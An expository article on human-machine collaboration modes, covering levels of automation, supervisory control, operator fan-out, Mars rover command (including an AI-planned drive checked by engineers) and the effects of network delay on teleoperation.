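# Human-machine collaboration modes in autonomous systems, and when either side should override the other

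## Control, authority and the division of work between people and machines

Most machines that act by themselves still work with a person. A pilot sets a heading and the autopilot holds it. A technician on a ship steers a robot along the seabed. A software agent fills a shopping basket, then waits for its user to approve the payment. Engineers and psychologists who study such pairs call their field human factors, or human-automation interaction, and much of it grew out of work on aviation in the mid-twentieth century. Their basic design problem is how to divide the work between the machine and the operator, the person who commands, drives or supervises it, on board or at a distance. A collaboration mode is a set of rules for who plans, who acts, who monitors and who may intervene. Deciding who may intervene causes the most trouble. One party overrides the other when its action takes effect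 against the other's input, or in place of an action the other failed to take. Designers have to decide beforehand when each may override the other.

### A car that brakes by itself

While a driver on a motorway is looking at a child in the back seat, the traffic ahead stops. The driver does not notice, but the car's radar detects the closing gap and its computer applies the brakes. Saying that the car "took over", as people would in everyday speech, conflates four separate things.

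Control means producing the inputs that move the machine at a given moment. A person and a computer can control different parts of the machine at once. For example, a vehicle's computer may control the brakes for a second or two while the driver still controls the steering wheel.

Ability means having the skill, time, information and tools to perceive the situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. The driver here knows how to brake but lacks the ability to do so because no time remains. If snow covered the radar, the computer would lack the ability instead.

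Authority is the power, fixed by design or by rule, to decide whose input takes effect. A car's manufacturer may give its computer the authority to brake, perhaps only in emergencies. If pressing the accelerator cancels the braking, the driver has authority over the computer even while the computer has control. The authority to exercise control is distinct from the authority to change who exercises it. For example, a car may be allowed to suggest that the driver take back the wheel but not to force the change.

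Responsibility means being answerable for the outcome, whether or not one was in control. A driver who looked away may be responsible for a collision even though the computer did the braking. If the computer brakes hard for a harmless road sign and a lorry hits the car from behind, the manufacturer may be responsible instead. Roughly speaking, before any accident the manufacturer is usually responsible for ensuring that the machine behaves as the standards require, and the driver for using it as the manual describes.

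Ability, authority, control and responsibility should match. Nobody should bear responsibility for more than they have the authority and ability to influence, or have authority over something they lack the ability to do. The worst mismatch leaves a person with all the responsibility for something a machine controls entirely. Milder mismatches are common, and some are deliberate. Around 2011, developers of experimental highly automated cars let the driver take back control in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre, even though the computer had stepped in because the driver was too slow. Liability law and regulation at the time required that a driver could always override the machine. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, connects the same four concepts to autonomy and accountability.

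### Four ways to inspect a flooded tunnel

Suppose a water company wants to find cracks in the lining of a flooded tunnel. It sends in a small swimming robot with lamps, a camera and sonar, connected by cable to an operator in a van at the entrance. The company could set up the work in four modes.

In command mode, the operator plans and the robot carries out the plan. For example, the operator orders it to photograph the lining between the 200-metre and 400-metre marks, and the robot works its own thrusters to do so. The operator monitors progress through the robot's reports and may stop the run or send a new order. This is close to supervisory control, which Murphy (2019) defines in *Telesystems*, a set of teaching slides on robotics, as people giving intermittent directives to a computer that closes the control loop by itself.

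In teleoperation, the operator controls the robot continuously. The operator plans the route, steers with a joystick, watches the video and sonar, and is the only one who can correct a mistake. A common addition is what Murphy calls guarded motion, in which the robot protects itself from the unintended effects of an instruction, for instance by stopping short of a wall the operator has not noticed.

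With shared control, the operator and the computer act on the same thrusters at the same time. The operator plans the route and pushes the stick forward, while the computer adds sideways thrust to keep the robot half a metre from the lining. Both monitor the clearance. Either can counteract the other, and the designers decide whose input takes priority when they conflict. According to Murphy, the person typically makes the deliberate choices and the robot provides the quick reactions.

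In near-autonomous operation, the robot both plans and acts. It chooses its route, checks its progress and contacts the operator only in some cases, such as when its software cannot classify an obstacle. The operator might answer that the obstacle is a fallen cable and that there is room to pass above it. Such help counts as remote assistance because the robot keeps control throughout, though the operator may still end the run.

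Real missions mix the modes. In 1995 a research vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego and steered itself for about 98 per cent of the way. A person took over for tasks such as getting on and off the interstate, and the person and computer shared the driving on other stretches. Murphy calls the trip autonomous but not fully autonomous, which is fair, but it also suggests that calling a system autonomous reveals little about how people and machines divide the work.

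### From Fitts's list to ten levels

The oldest guidance still in circulation on how designers should divide jobs between people and machines comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the report's eleven statements, which are paraphrased below.

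| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and being flexible about procedure | Holding information briefly, then wiping it |
| Keeping a great deal in memory for years and recalling what matters | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
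| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than their list suggests if it is read literally, as a rule to automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. They compared people with the machines of 1951 and wrote that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Machines have since overtaken people on several entries in the left-hand column, most obviously long-term storage. Fitts and his co-authors also recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of people's skills might matter to the division of work.

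The more serious criticism would apply even to an up-to-date list. The human factors researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, whom de Winter and Dodou quote, reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths that a designer can swap for one another. Giving a job to a computer changes the person's own job, often in ways nobody planned. An operator who no longer steers the tunnel robot has to watch it steer, possibly for hours, which takes a different skill and can go wrong in different ways.

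De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory. They argue that it explains the decisions designers have already made and captures the main pattern in them, that a job gets automated once a machine outperforms people at it. This is persuasive as history but less useful to a designer deciding what a new robot should do. Yet a 1997 review found that the list, or some variant of it, was still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

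The list also allows only two answers for each job, person or machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, needed something in between. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed over 188 pages how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' arms and sensors. A fully autonomous robot was beyond the engineering of the day, but a computer could already take over parts of the work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, give the short version of the resulting scale, which most later writers have used:

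| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator decides and does everything, with no help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the operator approves |
| 6 | The computer carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts, and always reports afterwards |
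| 8 | The computer acts, and reports if the operator asks |
| 9 | The computer acts, and selects whether to report |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, and disregards the operator |

The steps between levels differ in kind. From level 2 to level 4 the computer gives more and more advice, but the operator still chooses. An operator who does not respond blocks the action at level 5 but permits it at level 6. From level 7 upwards the operator has no say before the action, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the operator is told afterwards.

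Sheridan and Verplank's original table ran to three pages and listed the person's functions beside the computer's, with arrows showing which steps depended on which. According to its title, the table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", such as whether to turn left at a junction. Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers dropped the arrows and applied the scale to whole systems and teams.

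### Levels for each stage of a task

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens partly fixed this problem. They divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and let each stage have its own level of automation.

The tunnel robot could then work at a different level of automation in each stage. It sweeps its sonar and camera along the lining without waiting for instructions, then displays what it has recorded, which puts acquiring information at about level 7. Analysis is at level 3 because the software reduces several thousand photographs to the thirty that might contain a crack, and the operator judges those. The computer then recommends which crack to examine first, and the operator can take or ignore the advice, so deciding is at level 4. Acting is at level 1 because the operator drives the close approach by hand to protect the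 fragile old brickwork.

Those four numbers average 3.75. A robot with the opposite profile, on which the operator points the camera by hand while the computer does all the swimming, could have the same average. Both machines would be "partly automated", but they would need different control stations and differently trained operators, and they would go wrong in different ways.

The engineering body SAE International sorts road vehicles into six levels of automation, from 0, where the driver does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. Canellas and Haga (2020) argue in *Unsafe At Any Level* that the US road-safety regulator's use of such levels is a liability for both design and regulation.

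### Whether levels are worth keeping

Johnson and colleagues object to level scales in general, including those that are divided into stages. A level describes how independent the machine is, but they argue that a designer has to get interdependence right, meaning what the operator and the machine need from each other to do the job together.

At level 2, near the bottom of the scale, a tunnel robot's computer only lists the side passages the robot could enter. But if the computer has already left out two passages as too narrow, and the operator has no other way of knowing they exist, the computer has made the important choice. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power in such a case, which cannot be determined from the level number.

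They also point out that a single scale merges two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the capacity to do a job without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A robot at level 5 may be able to perform the whole inspection unaided but does nothing until somebody approves, so it is fully autonomous in the first sense and hardly autonomous in the second. The size of the task matters too, since any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task, as the tunnel robot is at holding its depth.

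Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues continued the criticism in the same journal with *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). According to the University of Colorado's summary, the first two myths are that autonomy has a single dimension and that its levels are clearly separate.

One reply is that the critics expect too much of the scale. Sheridan later said, in O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that it was meant to counter the popular belief that a system was either automated or not, and was never meant to guide designers. A stronger reply is that levels let researchers compare designs by experiment. The experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* varied which parts of a control task the computer did. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer drew up the options together than when either did so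 alone. Automating the choice among options lowered the operators' workload and improved their grasp of the situation, but improved performance only slightly.

Both sides can use that result. Finding it required comparing levels. But the joint arrangement, which would fall in the middle of any scale from low to high, did worse than the levels just above and below it, and such a scale gives no reason to expect that.

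In 2018, the argument centred on a position paper by the engineer David Kaber, who doubted that levels were useful in design, and on the replies to it in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered that a model of the overall degree of automation and its trade-offs could meet some of these doubts. Jamieson and Skraaning thought that Kaber's remedies could not restore confidence in levels. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, describes the other positions. Mica Endsley found levels useful but wanted a model that covered more of the design, while Mary Cummings saw no use for them beyond classifying systems. Other researchers have kept the scale and added to it. *The 4D LINT Model of Function Allocation* covers whether a person or a computer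 has control, and adds where control is located, how many agents hold it and how the arrangement adapts over time. Adding location fills a gap in the scale, since a driver in the seat and a driver a hundred kilometres away can both be at level 1.

Kaber proposes using the methods in sequence. At the concept stage, a team would use levels of automation to sketch possible divisions of work and get a rough forecast of each. It would use the analysis of interdependence that Johnson and colleagues favour later, in detailed design and prototype tests. This order seems about right for the tunnel robot. In the first week, a team can ask whether the robot should wait for approval before it enters a side passage (level 5) or go in unless the operator objects (level 6). If the team picks level 6, it still has to work out how many seconds the operator needs and what the screen must show in that time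 for a veto to be informed.

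## Commanding a machine that carries out orders by itself

Approving or vetoing a single step, such as entering a side passage, is only a small part of an operator's work in command mode. The operator also has to plan the job, put the plan into a form the machine can use, and follow what happens. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare this to managing staff, who turn a manager's general directions into detailed actions and report back in summary. The work can be hard, perhaps because the operator, like a manager, learns most of what happens from these reports.

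### The supervisory loop

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the operator's work into five repeating steps: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning.

In the flooded tunnel, the operator first plans what the robot should achieve, in what order, and when it should stop. The operator and the robot communicate little at this stage, although the computer can help by forecasting, for example, how long a slower, sharper survey would take.

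Instructing means turning the plan into commands that the computer can execute. The tunnel robot's operator specifies the stretch to photograph, the distance to keep from the lining and the conditions for stopping. The machine should also send information back to the operator. In *A Framework for Supporting Teamwork between Humans and Autonomous Systems*, DeKoven and Murphy want the machine to comment on the plan and suggest alternatives. The robot might warn that its photographs will blur at the requested speed.

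During the run, the robot sends back its position, its condition and a summary of its progress. The operator monitors these and makes small corrections, such as moving the robot from 50 to 60 centimetres off the lining. Nobody can follow everything in a complex system, so Sheridan and Hennessy want displays that show only what the operator needs for the current decision and that draw attention to problems. They also stress trust, because an operator who doubts the robot will spend time checking its thrusters and sensors one by one, even if the doubts are unfounded.

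Intervening means interrupting the automatic work to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency manually. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. Most cases are harder because the operator first has to find out what has gone wrong. A later version of the loop, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), makes diagnosis a separate step.

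After the run, the operator learns from the robot's records. Blurred pictures around the 300-metre mark might lead to a slower pass next time.

The steps run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting repeat in a loop that takes seconds in the tunnel. An intervention takes longer to lead to new instructions, and a lesson may not affect a plan until the next inspection. Communication delays disrupt monitoring and adjusting the most, because a correction is useless if it arrives after the machine has moved on.

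### Three ways to give an order

Operators can give the same job in several forms. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, lists five building blocks: a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include, and a policy that ranks outcomes by value. Practical orders usually combine several of them. Three common forms might look like this for the tunnel robot:

| Form of order | What the operator sends | What the robot works out |
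|---|---|---|
| List of waypoints | Go to the 200, 210, 220 … 400-metre marks along the left wall and take a photograph at each | How to use its thrusters between the marks |
| Goal with constraints | Photograph all the lining between 200 and 400 metres, stay out of side passages and be back by four o'clock | Route, speed and sequence |
| Named routine, adjusted | "Lining survey" from 200 to 400 metres, but do the left wall first | Whatever the routine and the adjustment leave open |

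A waypoint list is easy to check in advance because it shows roughly where the robot will go. But it takes a long time to write and adapts badly. In Miller's scheme, a machine given a plan must follow it regardless of the outcome, or report that it can't. If a fallen cable blocks the 270-metre mark, the robot stops and reports. A machine given a goal must achieve it by any means available, so the robot could swim around the cable and carry on. The operator then knows less about what the robot will do and has to think of everything it should avoid.

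Miller and Parasuraman borrowed the named routine from team sports, in which a coach calls a play and trained players already know most of what it involves. They call the approach a playbook. One prototype planned missions for teams of combat drones. The operator might pick a play called "Airfield Denial", which the software defines as a flight in, an attack and a flight out, perhaps with an attack on air defences too. The operator must then supply the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. After that, the operator can press "Finish Plan" to have the software fill in the rest, or open any part of the play and set its details, such as whether the drones fly in formation. A complete plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections. If the target is too far away for the drones' fuel, the software reports that it can't produce a workable plan.

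*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) supports the idea with experiments on a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, using plays, waypoints or both, and the flexible interface improved performance. But a game has fixed rules, so its designers can write plays for most of what will happen. Waypoints remain useful for situations that no play covers.

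### Waiting for consent or proceeding unless vetoed

Whatever form the order takes, designers must also decide whether the machine should wait for the operator's consent at a critical step (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) or proceed unless the operator vetoes it (level 6). The choice depends mainly on whether a wrong action or a missed one would do more harm.

Missile defence is a case for giving the operator a veto, because waiting for consent could mean being hit. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe an arrangement in which the operator can override the system until a critical moment, after which it responds to the incoming missile automatically. There is a stronger case for requiring consent with attack weapons, because a broken radio link would prevent anyone from objecting, so silence can't count as permission. Barnes and colleagues quote a 2012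 US Defense Department directive on semi-autonomous weapons, under which a weapon that loses communications must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not already selected.

Requiring consent also has drawbacks, because each request interrupts the operator and leaves a machine idle until the operator answers. A veto avoids the idle time, but it protects against mistakes only if the operator notices the warning, understands it and reacts in time. That becomes less likely as the operator supervises more machines.

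### How many machines one operator can command

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time, N, is how long a machine can run alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, I, is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. Each machine takes I minutes of attention out of every N + I, or a share of I/(N + I). The largest number of machines whose shares fit into one person's attention is therefore

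(N + I)/I = N/I + 1.

If a machine can run alone for 10 minutes and each interaction takes 2, one operator can handle up to 10/2 + 1 = 6 machines. While the first machine runs, the operator can spend 2 minutes on each of the other five and return just in time. In teleoperation, neglect time (how long a machine can run alone) is close to zero, so the formula gives one machine per operator.

Designers can raise the result by making the machine more capable or the interface quicker. Making the machine slower also raises it, because the neglect time gets longer even though the machine does no more work. The number therefore means little unless designers also measure the amount of work done. Olsen and Goodrich also note that interactions get longer with more machines, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing.

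The formula also assumes that the machines need help in turn. If two need it together, one has to wait, and a machine whose trouble the operator hasn't noticed waits longer still. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time, W, to the interaction time:

N/(I + W) + 1.

With an average wait of 3 minutes, the result falls from six machines to 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3. The correction is rough because a machine in a queue uses none of the operator's time, and Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit rather than a forecast.

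To measure the waits, they had twelve people, most with some piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones on missions against air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of the planning display. One version showed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third warned of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

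Operators took an average of 82 seconds to find and send a solution once they had turned to a drone in trouble. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, but 264 seconds when the operator had not realised that they needed help. These unnoticed waits made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Including the waits cut the estimated number of drones per operator by 36 per cent with the veto system and by up to 67 per cent with other displays.

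The display that gave advice did surprisingly badly. Its users became absorbed in smoothing out future busy periods and neglected drones that needed attention at the time. The exact percentages deserve little weight because only three people used each display and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. The long unnoticed waits are more informative, because operators could have shortened them without working any faster.

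Operators can also handle fewer robots when they misjudge how long a robot can run alone. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, split neglect time into the time a robot can run alone and the time the operator thinks it can. Suppose a robot can manage ten minutes but a cautious operator checks it after six. If each interaction takes two minutes, the operator can handle 6/2 + 1 = 4 robots instead of 6. An overconfident operator comes back too late and finds the robot idle. In their study, the two most common older formulas overestimated how many robots people could handle. In their model, the shortfall grows with the gap between the robot's ability and the operator's estimate of it.

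Barnes and colleagues doubt that such times help much in combat, where nobody can schedule the operator's attention in advance. The number of machines may also change during a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked for the colour of the one that had vanished. When the group shrank by two drones between clips, people tended to rate their workload at least as high as when the group had been the smaller size all along. This effect disappeared when the group size changed by eight or more, but large increases made the answers less accurate. Spotting a missing dot is much simpler than running a mission, so this is at most a hint that losing a few drones may not immediately reduce the operator's workload.

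One person has reportedly commanded a hundred robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes field trials for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at a US Army training site in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and ordered tactics such as surveying the outside of a building. Software picked suitable vehicles nearby, and drones with low batteries could swap out automatically. An algorithm classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates of workload.

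Only two people served as commanders, both trained members of the team that had built the system, so the trials are weak evidence of what an average operator could do. The results are still consistent with the formula, which counts the things that need separate attention, because the commanders mostly dealt with groups. Adams told Oregon State University that a commander picks a play and makes minor adjustments to it, much like a quarterback. Civil drone pilots in the United States, however, may fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on software that coordinates teams of machines. The formula will also matter to companies that want one person to look after many robotaxis.

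### Driving a rover on Mars

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to travel between them. If a rover sent back an image of a rock ahead, a driver's order to stop would reach it at least 25 minutes later. *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that this delay makes it impossible to drive a rover by joystick. NASA's rover planners have instead worked in command mode for 28 years. They study terrain images and data, sketch a route with waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send the plan through NASA's network of deep-space antennas for the rover to carry out.

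Because of the delay, people in the supervisory loop still plan, instruct and learn, but they can only monitor what has already happened, and they usually have to intervene by sending a new plan. The rover has to make quick corrections itself. On Perseverance, which landed in 2021, software called AutoNav looks for large rocks and steep slopes and steers around them. More than 90 per cent of the rover's journey has relied on autonomous driving, according to a JPL researcher quoted by IFLScience. Earlier rovers often had to drive very slowly to get around obstacles. Perseverance took five years and four months to cover the length of a marathon, reaching that distance in June 2026, while the older rover Opportunity took more than eleven years, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026). Perseverance's faster handling of obstacles probably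 helps explain the difference.

Planners sometimes leave the rover alone for longer, typically over weekends and holidays. In an early example described by NASA, they commanded a drive over three Martian days, and Perseverance covered about 510 metres without intervention from Earth. Planning this drive was harder than planning three separate days because the orders for the third day had to suit a position that the planners could only estimate.

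In December 2025 the mission team also handed much of the planning to an AI model. NASA JPL used Claude, a generative model made by Anthropic, to analyse orbital images and slope data. The model identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route with waypoints. Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

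The rover didn't move until people had sent the commands, but once it was driving, nobody on Earth could have stopped a wrong turn in time. AutoNav still chose the rover's exact path. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a tool that let planners replay the second drive afterwards and see why the rover had preferred one path to another. Both drives were well short of the rover's one-day record of 412 metres, set in June 2025 (NASA JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record*, 2025). Two successes show that a generative model can plan a drive, but not how often it would miss a hazard that an experienced planner would catch.

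### How command fails

Some failures begin with an incomplete order. AutoNav does not detect sand, so NASA's planners mark sandy areas as keep-out zones on the rover's map. If they missed one, the rover could follow its orders exactly and still drive into the sand.

The duty to report, which Miller attaches to most kinds of order, would not help in such a case, because it covers only orders that the machine can't carry out, and an incomplete order may be feasible. Named routines reduce the risk because their designers can build in a condition once for every later use. But a routine can also depend on assumptions that no longer hold, as when it includes a take-off step and the drone is already in the air. Trying out the plan in a simulator helps only if the simulator includes the hazard. The computer may also misinterpret what the operator meant, as Barnes and colleagues warn, so even a complete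 order can lead to the wrong action.

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Mary Cummings described a small experiment on flying an army drone. Supervisory control helped in normal conditions. When uncertainty grew, as in a simulated accident, it could slow the response, though it did no worse than manual control.

Sheridan and Hennessy had pointed to a likely reason decades earlier. A layered system hides most of its inner workings from the operator, which is efficient in normal operation but makes it hard to tell what state the system is in when something breaks. The operator may also have stopped watching closely. Before intervening, the operator has to notice the problem, work out what the machine has been doing and find a command that will change it. Cummings's result suggests that switching to manual control wouldn't necessarily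 be quicker. Cummings argued instead for giving operators more help in working through uncertain situations.

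## Driving a machine from a distance

Switching to manual control is even harder when the operator is far from the machine. In teleoperation, the operator sees only through the machine's sensors and controls it only through a communication link. The view is always slightly out of date, and the operator misses much of what a person on the spot would feel or notice.

### The loop from camera to thruster

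Suppose the water company moves the tunnel robot's operator from the van to an office 300 kilometres away and replaces the direct cable link with a mobile network. The robot's camera takes a picture, and a computer compresses and sends it. A computer in the office decompresses and displays it. The operator sees the robot drifting towards the lining, decides to correct it and pushes the stick. The command travels back, the thrusters turn, and the robot slowly changes course. A later picture shows the result, and the operator corrects again.

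In remote driving, video takes time to reach the operator, and commands take time to travel back to the machine. Khalil and Kwon (2026) measure these two delays separately in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*. Compressing and buffering the video add to the travel time, and the operator's reaction time adds further delay.

The machine can also be slow to respond. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes a road test in which a car took up to 0.75 seconds to follow the remote driver's steering. The car's steering system largely determined how it responded, so a faster network would have helped only partly.

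Remote operators also get less information than they would on site. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, notes that video gives a poor sense of depth and no view to the sides. Operators easily lose track of where a remote arm is and how fast it is moving, especially when they control it with a joystick. Several camera views, or one wide view that includes the base of the arm, can help. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), a study of remote driving in Las Vegas, lists not being able to feel the car among the problems that affect how remote drivers perceive and control it.

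In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1967) gave operators intermittent pictures instead of continuous ones, and their performance did not seem to suffer.

### Why delay makes corrections overshoot

Say the operator wants to keep the robot half a metre from the lining, and the stick sets its sideways speed. The robot's position is then the running total of its past movements, which engineers call an integrating process. The further off the robot looks, the harder the operator pushes. The gain, K, is the speed commanded per unit of error. At a gain of 2 per second, an error of 20 centimetres leads to a push of 40 centimetres per second. If T is the delay around the whole loop and e(t) is the error at time t, the error changes at the rate

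e′(t) = −K · e(t − T).

Without delay, the error shrinks smoothly at any gain. With a delay of 0.6 seconds and a gain of 2, the robot reaches the right distance after half a second, but the screen still shows it 20 centimetres off, so the operator keeps pushing. The robot overshoots by 14 centimetres before it turns back, then settles after progressively smaller swings. With the same delay and a gain of 3, the first overshoot is 26 centimetres, more than the original error, and the swings keep growing.

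Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out where the behaviour changes, using a time scale on which the gain is 1. For other gains, the product K·T takes the place of the delay:

| K·T | What happens to the error |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/e (about 0.37) | It dies away without overshooting |
| Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57) | It swings from side to side, less each time |
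| Above π/2 | It swings from side to side, more each time |

*Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) gives the same upper limit in terms of the gain, K·T < π/2. A delay of 0.6 seconds therefore limits the gain to 1.57/0.6, or about 2.6 per second. To avoid any overshoot, an operator must keep the gain below about 0.6 per second, which means correcting very gently.

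The π/2 comes from the timing of the corrections. At the limit, the robot swings steadily, and each full swing takes four times the delay. Corrections then arrive a quarter of a swing late, so the thrusters push hardest just as the robot passes the position where it should stop. The change from stable to unstable can be abrupt. In an example from Frank's *Control Theory Tutorial* (2018) with a gain of 5, the system is stable at a delay of 0.25, where the product is 1.25, but unstable at a delay of 0.33, where it is 1.65.

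In a car, speed acts much like gain, because the same turn of the wheel moves a faster car sideways sooner. Ji, Avedisov and colleagues (2024) therefore analyse the stability of remote driving with a single scaled delay that combines latency and speed. With a video delay of 0.3 seconds, a remote driver at 50 km/h sees the road from about 4 metres behind the car's actual position.

People vary how strongly they correct errors, rather than using a fixed gain. They also slow down, look ahead to the next bend and learn to anticipate the delay. The formula explains why delay causes trouble, but it can't predict the exact delay at which a particular driver will lose control.

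### Move, wait, move again

According to McCandlish, William Ferrell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that people could handle objects remotely despite a long delay. Some engineers in the early 1960s had supposed this was impossible. Ferrell put a delay between an operator's controls and a simple remote arm, which could move in two directions and grasp. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reports that most operators found the same strategy without instruction. They moved the arm part of the way, stopped until the delayed feedback had caught up, and moved again.

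Waiting to see the result of each command before sending the next avoids overshoot, because the operator never corrects an error that an earlier command has already dealt with. It also makes the task take longer. Using data collected without a delay, Ferrell could accurately predict how long a task would take with one.

In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) repeated the experiment with a more capable arm that copied the movements of the operator's own arm and hand. Black was interested in space work, where a signal to the Moon and back through a relay satellite takes five to six seconds. To delay the picture, Black ran one video tape through two recorders 26.25 inches apart, so that the second played back the scene 3.5 seconds after the first recorded it. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over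 a peg.

They did all of it by moving and waiting, and the time they took rose in proportion to the number of waits. If a job takes 10 seconds without delay and the operator stops six times, a 3.5-second delay adds at least 21 seconds. The delay did the most harm in the final positioning, which needed the most precision. Three people is a tiny sample, but the result agrees with Ferrell's and makes sense, since operators doing precise work need to check the result more often.

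The strategy works only if nothing important happens during the wait. A wooden block will stay where it is for 3.5 seconds, but a car at 50 km/h would travel almost 50 metres in that time.

### How much delay remote drivers can handle

A driver in traffic can't stop after every turn of the wheel, so later researchers tested how much delay people can tolerate while driving continuously. Several of their results point to about 0.3 seconds, but the evidence is weaker than that agreement suggests.

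In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, delaying the commands by 0 to 0.5 seconds in steps of 0.1. The robot's average speed and its average sideways distance from the intended path both first got significantly worse between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. The sideways-distance measure came from a 2019 study of remote driving by Neumeier and colleagues, which tested 28 people in a driving simulator and also found worse driving at about 0.3 seconds. In the 2025 study, brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, perhaps because people can make up for a small delay by trying harder.

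Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, asked 20 licensed drivers to make a double lane change between rows of cones in a simulator. They tested seven delays from 0 to 0.9 seconds, added up each car's distance from the middle of the path and counted the cones it hit. They put the limit at 0.3 seconds, above which drivers hit significantly more cones. Drivers' ability to follow the path seemed to decline later and more gradually. Path errors were about the same at 0.3 seconds as with no delay, about 60 per cent larger at 0.5 seconds and nearly four times as large at 0.9 seconds. Only the errors at 0.5 seconds and above were significantly larger than those with no delay.

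Chen's participants slowed down as the delay grew, which is consistent with the stability formula, but Lim's drivers went faster at the longest delays. This may be because hitting a simulated cone has no consequences.

Even trained drivers have trouble with a delay of 0.3 seconds. In *Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six trained staff members drove 51 passengers in a simulation, and another car cut in during each trip. On the poor connection, the round trip took 0.3 seconds on average and varied by about 0.1 seconds either way, and 2 per cent of the data packets were lost. In the minute before the other car cut in, the simulator counted an average of 23.8 lane departures on the poor connection, compared with 14.7 on a good one. The count was high even on the good connection, so the difference is more informative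 than the totals. The drivers also made large steering movements more often on the poor connection.

Han and colleagues changed the delay, its variability and the packet loss at once, so their experiment can't show which caused the harm. Engineers often blame variability, and *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which people tolerated small, steady delays better than highly variable ones. But variable delay did not consistently worsen driving in Neumeier's simulator, so the question seems open.

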